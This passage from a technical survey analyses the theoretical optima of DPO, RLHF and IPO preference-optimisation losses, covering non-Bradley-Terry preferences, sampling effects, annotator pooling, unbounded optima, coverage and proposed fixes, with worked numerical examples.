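Yang and colleagues hold that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the target policy ranks preferred responses first, but they concede in an appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid either way. Their remaining argument is that the DPO loss on a pair always falls as the preferred response becomes relatively more probable, so DPO has no finite optimum, while RLHF stops at a finite point that may still favour the worse response.

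This overlooks the randomness of Bradley-Terry labels. A response $y$ whose reward is higher than that of $y'$ by $\Delta r$ still loses some comparisons, and those losses stop DPO from raising its relative probability without limit. Since the population loss is lowest when predicted and true preferences match, an unrestricted DPO policy reaches

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y'\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta},$$

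which is also the RLHF solution, whether the right-hand side is positive or negative. The optimum runs off to infinity only if the same response wins every time, and then the labels no longer follow a Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards.

The same algebra applies to what *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls "premature satisfaction". The paper gives an example with $\beta = 1$ in which the reference log-odds are −3 and training has raised them to −1. The policy still gives the worse response a higher probability, but the weight on DPO's gradient when the better response wins has already dropped to 0.12. Whether this is premature depends on the true preference. If $\Delta r = 2$, the better response wins 88% of the time, the updates that raise and lower the log-odds cancel on average, and −1 is the target. If $\Delta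 r = 4$, the average update keeps raising the log-odds until they reach +1.

Wrongly ranked pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference policy that had already undergone preference training favoured the worse response in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. Yang and colleagues estimate that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, the target policy itself would rank 45.5% of pairs wrongly. That implies a best possible ranking accuracy of about 54%, compared with the 99% that Chen and colleagues calculated for Zephyr. The models, datasets and assumed rewards all differ. In Yang and colleagues' data, $\Delta r/\beta$ averages 0.20, so the average $\Delta r$ is only 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference that small would mean people chose the better response only 50.5% of the time. The reward scores were therefore probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale, which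 would make the 45.5% estimate too high.

Both groups propose losses that push harder on these pairs, and both report better results than DPO. The difference was largest when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. Their method then had a length-adjusted win rate of 24% to 28% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. These results support the groups' criticism of DPO's objective, but they don't show that DPO failed to reach that objective's target, since the new losses aim at a different policy.

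A policy that matched its target exactly could still have low ranking accuracy if the reference policy strongly favoured the worse responses, so low accuracy alone is not evidence of a representation failure. To show that the policy class is too small, researchers would have to use known rewards to compare the trained log-odds with the reference log-odds plus $\Delta r/\beta$, and show that the error persists with more data and training but shrinks with a larger model.

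## Preferences that no reward function generates

Some preferences do not come from any reward function. Even an unrestricted policy cannot match them, because DPO derives every predicted preference from implicit rewards, one number for each response. The target policy is undefined for these preferences because it is defined in terms of a reward function. DPO usually still has an optimum, but that optimum depends on which responses people compare, and the result of two-stage RLHF depends on this in the same way.

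### Reward differences around a triangle

If people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $p$, the log-odds of that preference are $f(y,y') = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in reward. Around any three responses A, B and C, these differences cancel:

$$f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = 0.$$

Wills and colleagues prove that preferences come from a reward function exactly when this sum is zero for every three responses. One such reward is $r(y) = f(y,y_0)$, where $y_0$ is any fixed response.

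A cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, always breaks the condition, but a consistent ranking can break it too. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, for B over C and for A over C, so that people choose the better response 73% of the time in every pair. This could happen if people notice which response is better but not by how much. The log-odds around the triangle then sum to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, but the condition requires 0. A reward function that fits the first two comparisons would give A a reward 2 higher than C's, which implies that people choose A over C 88% of the time instead of 73%.

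Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl, and they define the triangle-curl as the average of its square:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(Y_1,Y_2)+f(Y_2,Y_3)+f(Y_3,Y_1))^2\big].$$

The three responses are independent draws from the distribution that supplies responses for comparison. In the example, uniform draws give three different responses 2/9 of the time. The squared curl is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so $\mathcal{I} \approx 0.22$. A cycle with log-odds of 1 on each side has a curl of 3 and a triangle-curl of 2.

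### What more capacity can and cannot remove

The excess loss is the gap between a policy's DPO loss and the lowest loss of any predictor, including one that treats each pair separately. Wills and colleagues prove that the smallest excess loss a model can reach is at most

$$\tfrac18\,\min_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta s-\Delta s^*)^2\big]+\tfrac1{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

Here $s$ ranges over the scores the model can express, and $\Delta s$ is the difference between two scores. The scores $s^*$ are the least-squares fit to the true log-odds, and each response's score is its average log-odds against responses drawn from the same distribution. In the example, the scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which leaves an error of 1/3 on every pair.

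A larger model can make the first term arbitrarily small if $s^*$ varies smoothly with the input. For networks of depth $L$ and width $N$, the bound on this term falls in proportion to $(LN)^{-4h/d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $h \le 1$ measures smoothness, so it falls slowly when $d$ is large. The second term depends only on the preferences and on how often each response occurs, so model size does not affect it.

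Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound of $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$ on the excess loss when all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. In the example, the excess loss is 0.0074, between the lower bound of 0.0015 for $\delta = 0.2$ and the upper bound of 0.0093 for an unrestricted model. Both bounds are informative here, but the lower one becomes weak when some preferences are nearly certain.

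An excess loss of this size is not necessarily harmful. The best-fitting scores in the example still rank A above B and B above C, so contextual preference accuracy is as high as possible. Triangle-curl measures how poorly scores can predict the probabilities, not how poorly they rank the responses.

It is also hard to measure in practice. Wills and colleagues leave an estimator to future work. A dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt contains no triangles, so an unrestricted policy could fit every pair exactly, regardless of how people would have compared either response with a third.

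### The optimum that DPO still has

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study an unrestricted policy and arbitrary preferences. They assume that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from a distribution $\mu$ that gives every response a positive probability. They prove that the DPO optimum is then unique, because the loss is strictly convex in the differences between implicit rewards. But a finite optimum exists only if no response, or group of responses, wins every comparison with the rest.

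At the optimum, every response $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,p(y\succ y').$$

The policy therefore predicts each response's average win rate correctly, even when it gets the individual pairs wrong. In the example with equal frequencies, the implicit rewards are $s$, 0 and $-s$, and the condition becomes $\sigma(s)+\sigma(2s)=2\sigma(1)$, which gives $s\approx0.68$. The policy predicts that A beats B and B beats C 66% of the time each, and that A beats C 80% of the time. The true figure is 73% for all three pairs.

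Changing the pair frequencies changes this compromise. Let $a$ be the fitted gap between A and B, and let $b$ be the gap between B and C. The optimum satisfies

$$n_{AB}\big[\sigma(1)-\sigma(a)\big]=n_{BC}\big[\sigma(1)-\sigma(b)\big]=n_{AC}\big[\sigma(a+b)-\sigma(1)\big],$$

so the error on each pair is inversely proportional to its frequency. The table sets B's implicit reward to zero and uses a uniform reference policy with $\beta=1$.

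| Frequency of pairs A–B, B–C, A–C | Implicit rewards of A, B, C | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.68, 0, −0.68 | (0.569, 0.287, 0.145) |
| 10, 1, 1 | 0.95, 0, −0.58 | (0.624, 0.240, 0.135) |
| 1, 10, 1 | 0.58, 0, −0.95 | (0.562, 0.316, 0.122) |
| 1, 1, 10 | 0.53, 0, −0.53 | (0.516, 0.305, 0.180) |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) |

In the last row, nobody compares A with C, and the policy fits both remaining pairs exactly.

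Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum of an unrestricted policy is the same for every full-support pair distribution $\mu$ only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If nearly all comparisons involve the same two responses, the optimum has to match the preference probability for that pair almost exactly. An optimum that was the same for every $\mu$ would have to match the probabilities for all pairs, which is possible only when a reward function generates the preferences. Pair frequencies can affect the optimum because the policy class is too small or because no reward function generates the preferences, and unlimited data removes neither cause.

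### IPO and changes in ranking

Identity preference optimization (IPO), whose authors wanted a method that copes with deterministic labels, does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. It maximises how often the policy's responses beat responses drawn from $\mu$, minus the usual KL penalty. This is the objective $J$ with the average win rate in place of the reward, so the formula for the target policy gives its optimum directly:

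$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w_\mu(y)/\beta},\qquad w_\mu(y)=\sum_{y'}\mu(y')\,p(y\succ y').$$

DPO has no such closed form in general, but its optimality condition shows that its implicit rewards rank the responses by average win rate, as IPO's do. The left side of that condition is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, and the right side is the average win rate $w_\mu(y)$. Chen and colleagues prove their ranking results for IPO, but this argument extends them to DPO with the same sampling.

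Now suppose that A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A beats every other response more often than not, so voting theorists would call it a Condorcet winner. The table shows IPO's result with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, counting a response's win rate against itself as 50%.

| Sampling probabilities of A, B, C | Average win rates | IPO policy |
|---|---|---|
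| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.567, 0.600, 0.333 | (0.401, 0.560, 0.039) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.540, 0.520, 0.360 | (0.504, 0.413, 0.083) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.590, 0.810, 0.450 | (0.097, 0.879, 0.024) |

With uniform sampling, B ranks above A because it beats C by a much larger margin than A does. DPO also ranks B above A, giving A an implicit reward 0.15 lower than B's. This preference reversal occurs with an unrestricted policy, unlimited data and equal pair frequencies.

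Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids such reversals for all preferences. For any set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some distribution puts the winner first. Sampling the winner almost all the time works, because the winner is then compared mostly with itself and ties, while every other response is compared mostly with the winner and loses on average. But developers would need to know the winner in advance. Chen and colleagues also show that, for some consistent rankings, no sampling distribution with full support preserves the order.

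The order is preserved when preferences are strongly transitive. This means that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. All Bradley-Terry preferences have this property, and so does the earlier example in which every better response wins 73% of the time. Different pair frequencies changed the gaps in that example but not the order.

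It is unclear how often real preferences lack this property. Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on several attributes, and found 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. But they compared each pair on a randomly chosen attribute and filtered the tables, so these counts are not an estimate of how often ordinary annotators produce cycles.

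### Annotators who disagree

Pooling labels from different people is a common way to get preferences that no single reward function generates. Each person may follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the average of several logistic functions is generally not a logistic function of one reward difference.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, if pairs are sampled uniformly, a single unrestricted reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the others. This is $w_\mu$ with uniform $\mu$, so the result is a special case of the ranking argument above.

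A high Borda count does not imply a high average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it raises utility by 5 units for 20% of users and lowers it by 1 unit for the other 80%. Average utility rises by 0.2, but if everyone always chooses what they prefer, mentioning the grant wins only 20% of comparisons. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, it wins 41%, because people with weaker preferences make more mistakes. The labels then contain some information about how much people care, but not enough for mentioning the grant to win most comparisons.

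No way of fitting the data can fully solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to determine which response has the higher average utility. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves a related result with only two annotators and two responses. If the annotators' reward differences are 10 and −20, the pooled preference is almost exactly 50%. Differences of 20 and −10 give almost the same pooled preference, but their average has the opposite sign.

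Disagreement is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the disagreement amounts to independent noise with the same distribution for every response.

Pooling labels made under different instructions has the same effect as pooling labels from different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's data, in which some labels favor the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, the one trained on helpfulness labels for 52%, and the one trained on both for 25%. The combined data did not record which standard each label was based on. These results are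 for reward models, so they only suggest what a policy would learn.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility an alignment method can lose. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose the option with higher utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

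If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $\kappa/2$ when there are many responses. For people who choose the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and this limit is about 2.34. Without a KL constraint, the distortion of DPO and RLHF is at most the square of this limit, or about 5.5. Their distortion grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in $\kappa$.

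With a limit on the KL divergence, worst-case distortion is much larger and grows exponentially in $\kappa$. A version of Gölz and colleagues' construction with $\kappa=5$ shows why. For 97% of people, responses A, B and C have utilities 0.2, 0 and 1. For the other 3%, B has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. People choose A over B 71% of the time, but B beats C more often than A does (3.6% of comparisons versus 3.2%) because the minority strongly prefers B to C.

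If almost all comparisons involve C, the fitted reward ranks B above A. This does little harm if the policy can give C. But if the reference policy almost never gives C and the KL limit prevents a large increase, the policy must choose between A and B. Optimising the fitted reward then favours B, even though its average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19.

This example requires the compared responses to come from a distribution very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether exponential distortion can occur when the two distributions are the same, which is closer to common practice. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded.

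### Near-duplicate responses

The fitted ranking depends on average win rates, so adding copies of a response can change the ranking by changing the mix of responses that each one is compared against. In the example where A beats B and C 60% of the time, uniform sampling ranks B first. Adding two near-copies of A makes three of the five responses versions of A, which is equivalent to sampling A 60% of the time. A then ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

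Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward fitting is not robust to such near-duplicates. Their remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that the weighted fit is robust if preference probabilities change smoothly with the responses. In practice, this requires a similarity measure that matches what people regard as the same answer.

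*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) finds a more severe failure when people choose among three or more responses at once. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and they see two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The popular answers split their supporters and get 30% of the choices each, while the less popular one gets 40%. The many-response version of the DPO loss assumes that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It therefore gives the less popular answer a reward $\log(4/3)$ higher than that of either popular answer.

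Xu and colleagues prove that both DPO and two-stage RLHF can fail in this way with three or more responses, but not with pairs. This is consistent with Procaccia and colleagues' result. In Xu and colleagues' model, people prefer the popular kind 60% of the time and are indifferent between two answers of the same kind. These pairwise preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so duplicates cannot change the fit.

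One experiment used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, who favoured GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. When each training choice instead contained three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, accuracy fell below 50%. The experiment used a single prompt, but the theory predicts this failure.

### Why two-stage RLHF shares these failures

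When neither the reward model nor the policy is restricted, two-stage RLHF and DPO fit the same scores and reach the same policy. Two-stage RLHF therefore shares DPO's excess loss from triangle-curl, dependence on sampling, tendency to follow Borda counts, losses from pooling, and two kinds of failure on near-duplicates.

A larger reward model can help RLHF when only the policy class is too small, but it doesn't help when no reward function generates the preferences, because it still gives each response a single score. If the policy class is also too small, RLHF and DPO can differ again. Collecting new pairs from the current policy changes $\mu$ and therefore the fitted scores, and repeated rounds can compound these changes.

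Avoiding the problem requires a method that doesn't reduce preferences to scores. Nash learning from human feedback uses the pairwise preference probabilities directly and looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most about $\kappa/2$, whichever pairs people compare. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a lower distortion, because the comparisons don't contain the information needed to reduce it further.

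## Losses with no finite or unique optimum

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the less preferred response in a pair sometimes wins, which keeps DPO's optimum finite. Many real preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so the same response always wins within the data. The DPO loss may then have no finite minimizer. If the pairs also have no responses in common, very different policies can bring the loss equally close to zero. Both problems can occur even when the policy class contains the target and a reward function generates the preferences.

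### Labels that always agree

Suppose the data for a prompt contain a single comparison, which $y_w$ won. Write

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

The DPO loss is then $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, which falls toward zero as $h$ rises but never reaches it. The table shows how much the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ must grow, relative to the reference policy, to reach a given loss.

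| Loss | Growth in odds at β = 1 | Growth in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1 (no change) | 1 (no change) |
| 0.10 | 9.5 | 6 × 10⁹ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10²⁰ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10³⁰ |

Here $\beta$ only sets how far the policy must move from the reference policy to reach a given loss. It no longer limits that movement, and no value of $\beta$ makes the optimum finite. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove this for datasets in which no two pairs share a response and every response has its own parameter. They note that $\beta$ can slow the optimiser but can't change the limit it approaches.

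A single label can also favour the worse response. If people prefer the better response 88% of the time, this happens in 12% of single comparisons, and the loss then keeps falling as the policy favours the worse response more strongly, without limit. Collecting more labels per pair fixes this only gradually, since all the labels still agree 69% of the time with three labels and 28% with ten.

The policy class also affects whether the optimum is finite. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that DPO with a log-linear policy is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Logistic regression has no finite solution when the data are separable, meaning that moving the parameters in a single direction raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's in every pair.

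Suppose the data in the running example contain one win for response 2 over response 1 and one for response 1 over response 3. An unrestricted policy can keep widening both margins, so the loss has no finite optimum and the policy approaches always giving response 2. The one-parameter policy can't widen both, because a negative $u$ fits the first label and a positive $u$ fits the second. Its optimum is finite, at $u \approx -0.42$. Greater capacity therefore makes it more likely that no finite optimum exists. A model with billions of parameters can probably separate a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs, unless the labels contradict each other directly.

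When a separate reward model is fitted to the same labels, its reward gaps also grow without limit. But developers can keep the rewards finite by stopping its training early, regularising it or clipping its output. The KL penalty in the second stage of RLHF then limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

### One pair, many optimal policies

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, illustrate how widely policies with the same DPO loss can differ. Suppose the reference probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ are 0.02 and 0.01, $\beta = 1$, and the best fit requires the odds to grow tenfold. The loss then requires only that

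$$\pi_\theta(y_w) = 20\,\pi_\theta(y_l).$$

This is one equation for two unknown probabilities. Its solutions form a straight line that runs all the way down to zero.

| Policy | Preferred response | Other response | All remaining responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.693 |
| Both rise | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.095 |
| Only the preferred one rises | 0.0286 | 0.0014 | 0.97 | 0.095 |
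| Both fall | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.996 | 0.095 |
| Both almost vanish | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | almost 1 | 0.095 |

The paper's own example of both probabilities falling, 0.001 and 0.0002, doesn't satisfy the equation, but the pair 0.004 and 0.0002 does.

If the label is certain, the loss can approach zero while the probabilities of both the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$ vanish. For example, this happens when $y_w$ has probability $10^{-k}$, $y_l$ has probability $10^{-2k}$, and $k$ grows. Fisch and colleagues show that, for pairs with no responses in common, the loss reaches its lower limit whenever the losing responses' probabilities go to zero and the winning ones stay positive, however small. The optimal policies therefore include some that almost never give any response from the training data.

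### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in 2023 partly because DPO can become nearly deterministic without a reward model to regularise it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives their loss for one labelled pair:

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The target follows from IPO's objective, which uses average win rates in place of rewards. If two responses are equally common and one always beats the other, their average win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win. The difference is 0.5, so the optimal $h$ is $0.5/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the winning response over the other grow by a finite factor of $e^5 \approx 148$.

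Win rates can differ by at most 1, but the log-odds that DPO fits are unbounded. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses this difference to explain why DPO's implicit reward can overwhelm the KL penalty and IPO's preferences can't. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO becomes a linear regression when the policy is log-linear. A linear regression has a finite solution even when the data are separable. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues found DPO prone to overfitting in a small synthetic problem where IPO could avoid it.

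Asadi and colleagues point out that IPO amounts to replacing each certain label with a 62% preference, and that the ordinary DPO loss also has a finite target when labels are softened. The squared loss is therefore not essential for a finite target. But that target can still be extreme when $\beta$ is small.

IPO also has the same target for every pair with a single label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this pushes the policy too far on close pairs and not far enough on clear ones. The criticism is weaker when a pair has many labels. If $y_w$ wins a fraction $p$ of them, the conflicting targets average to $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, so closer preferences produce smaller changes.

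Fisch and colleagues found that adding a preference label that agrees with the existing ones can shrink the gap IPO puts between two responses. Suppose C beats B and B beats A in the data, with $\beta = 0.1$. IPO separates C from A by 10 on the log scale. Adding the label C over A shrinks that gap to 6.7, because the new comparison has a target of only 5.

A fixed target may also be too small to correct the reference policy. In their study of ranking accuracy, Chen and colleagues note that IPO adds a constant margin to the reference log-odds. If the reference policy makes the worse response 1,000 times as probable as the better one, IPO at $\beta = 0.1$ still leaves the worse response about 7 times as probable.

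IPO makes the optimum finite but not unique. It controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far either one is from its reference value, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes, so both can still fall almost to zero.

### A penalty on seen responses only

The DPO derivation starts from a KL penalty on every possible response, but the same loss also follows from a much weaker penalty. Write $t(y) = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $f(t) = t\log t$, so that the KL divergence is $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)f(t(y))$. Now restrict the sum to responses in the data. At the optimum, moving a little probability between $y_w$ and $y_l$ can't improve the objective, so

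$$r(y_w)-\beta f'(t(y_w)) = r(y_l)-\beta f'(t(y_l)).$$

Since $f'(t) = 1+\log t$, this gives $r(y_w)-r(y_l)=\beta h$. Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss. The derivation does not require a penalty on other responses. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove this result for DPO and a wide family of related losses.

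The two objectives have different optima. Let $\hat r$ be the highest reward of any unseen response. When only seen responses carry a penalty, the optimal probability of each of them is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\hat r)/\beta-1},$$

provided these probabilities sum to less than 1. The rest goes to the best unseen response. If some unseen response is at least as good as every seen one, the exponent is −1 or lower, so every seen response keeps at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. This happens even when all the rewards are equal, because $t\log t$ is negative between 0 and 1 and lowest at $t = 1/e$. In the full KL divergence, the terms for unseen responses offset this gain.

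In the running example with $\beta = 1$, suppose people compare only responses 1 and 3. The optimum under the restricted penalty is (0.045, 0.938, 0.017), while the target policy is (0.245, 0.665, 0.090). Response 1 is 2.72 times as probable as response 3 in both policies, so they have the same DPO loss. If people instead compare only responses 1 and 2, the unseen response, response 3, is the worst, so the condition for the $1/e$ limit fails and the optimum is (0.269, 0.731, 0).

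Pipano and colleagues reasonably call the condition mild, because a prompt usually has only two seen responses and some other response is very likely to be at least as good. But the DPO loss contains no information about which unseen responses are good, so nothing in it favours the best of them. The theorem shows that the loss permits a large fall in the probability of every seen response, but not that training produces one. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the optimiser.

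### Coverage

Coverage is how well the data represent the responses a policy might give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the reference policy generates the pairs. Its "global coverage" condition requires $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to be below some constant $C$ for every policy and response. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall in $J$ is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference policy.

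Without global coverage, a policy can minimize the DPO loss and still give responses that the reference policy never gives. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference policy gives only responses 1 and 2. Suppose also that DPO's implicit reward, after adding the constant $\beta\log Z$, is too low by 0.1 for both of them. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum, and $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01. But both probabilities are $e^{-0.1/\beta}$ times their correct values, and response 3 gets the remaining probability, which is 9.5% at $\beta = 1$ and 63% at $\beta = 0.1$. Since the reference policy never gives response 3, the KL divergence is infinite and $J$ is $-\infty$.

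The KL divergence is infinite only if the reference probability of response 3 is exactly zero, and a language model does not normally assign zero probability. With a reference probability of $10^{-10}$ and $\beta = 1$, response 3 adds only about 2 to the KL divergence. The practical problem is that low error on the data doesn't prevent the policy from shifting substantially toward responses outside it.

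RLHF multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the learned reward, so a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. If the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, Song and colleagues prove that the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. RLHF then needs coverage only of policies within that distance. This is an advantage, but the bound can be loose, since it is 100 when $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence still allows some responses to become exponentially more probable.

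*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF's second stage. It proves that every optimal PPO policy also minimises the DPO loss, but that some DPO minimisers favour unseen responses and do not maximise PPO's objective. The proof assumes an unrestricted policy, so it does not cover the one-parameter running example. The paper also notes that a reward model trained on narrow data can overrate unseen responses, so RLHF does not fully escape the coverage problem. RLHF does have the advantage of generating responses outside the preference data during training. Song and colleagues object that the paper's counterexample needs arbitrarily large reward errors, unlike their own.

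A restricted policy class can help here by linking unseen responses to seen ones. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, each with two features, where the features of response 2 are halfway between those of responses 1 and 3. If the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, a log-linear policy trained only on comparisons of responses 1 and 2 can learn to rank response 3 highest. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make response 3 the worst.) Starting from equal probabilities at $\beta = 1$, DPO reaches about (0.0001, 0.011, 0.989). Both seen responses correctly lose probability, since response 3 has the highest reward.

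Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and labels for only half of the responses. DPO made the preferred responses less likely but made the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. In a second simulation, the 500 responses had no shared features, so the labels for half of them could not be used to predict anything about the rest. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses.

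### Penalising changes outside the data

The most direct remedy is to restore the penalty that the loss leaves out. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) generates responses from the current policy during training and adds a KL penalty on them to the DPO loss. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO also beat DPO on a general chat benchmark, 30.7% to 28.4%, but that version included an additional length penalty and took 18 hours to train instead of 3.

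Fisch and colleagues' "pessimistic" DPO instead adds $\gamma\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which becomes large if the policy's probability for any response the reference policy gives falls close to zero. For an unrestricted policy and a reference policy that gives every response some probability, the combined loss has exactly one finite optimum. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that every response outside the data keeps its reference probability. In the example with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, setting $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$ raises the preferred response's probability to 0.03 and lowers the other's to 0.0000015. The remaining responses keep their combined probability of 0.97.

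### Distilling a reward model

Reward distillation gives each pair its own finite target. Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model and then fit the policy's implicit reward differences to its scores with the loss

$$\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)-\beta h\big)^2,$$

where $h$ now compares $y_1$ with $y_2$. If the pairs cover all responses and the policy is unrestricted, the optimum is the target policy for that reward. A single pair still fixes only a ratio, so distillation alone does not make the optimum unique. Fisch and colleagues therefore also combine it with the pessimistic penalty, and in one version they use five reward models instead of one.

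They tested these methods on summarisation with Google's PaLM 2-XS, using training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of comparisons. A separate reward model, which tended to favour longer summaries, supplied the labels and the final scores. When the longer summary won at most half of the training comparisons, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO. On a dialogue dataset without this artificial bias, the five-model version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, only slightly more often than DPO, which beat it 64.2% of the time.

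Pessimistic DPO without distillation showed no advantage over the distilled methods, even though it also removes the degenerate optima. Much of the distilled methods' improvement may therefore come from the reward models' more informative targets. The five reward models had different length biases, which could help correct a bias in the training data whether or not DPO's optimum is finite.

### Constraining the pair's probabilities

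Asadi and colleagues add a second equation for the two unknown probabilities. The two main versions of their method, C-3DPO (later renamed C2-DPO), keep either the sum of the two probabilities or the sum of their logarithms at its reference value. Either constraint, combined with a finite target for the ratio of the probabilities, gives a unique solution in which the preferred response becomes more likely and the other less likely.

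In the example where the odds must grow tenfold, preserving the sum of the two probabilities gives 0.0286 for the preferred response and 0.0014 for the other, while preserving the sum of their logarithms gives 0.063 and 0.0032. The difference matters more when the label is certain, because the preferred response can then take nearly all the probability if the sum of logarithms is preserved, but can never rise above 0.03 if the sum of probabilities is.

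In practice, C2-DPO uses a penalty instead of an exact constraint, so the preferred response can still lose probability. The logarithmic version did better against DPO in direct comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained with it also scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, than models trained with DPO or three other proposed fixes. But Asadi and colleagues observed that raising the preferred response's probability does not always produce the best model, and that the best results usually involve raising the probability of some unseen answers.

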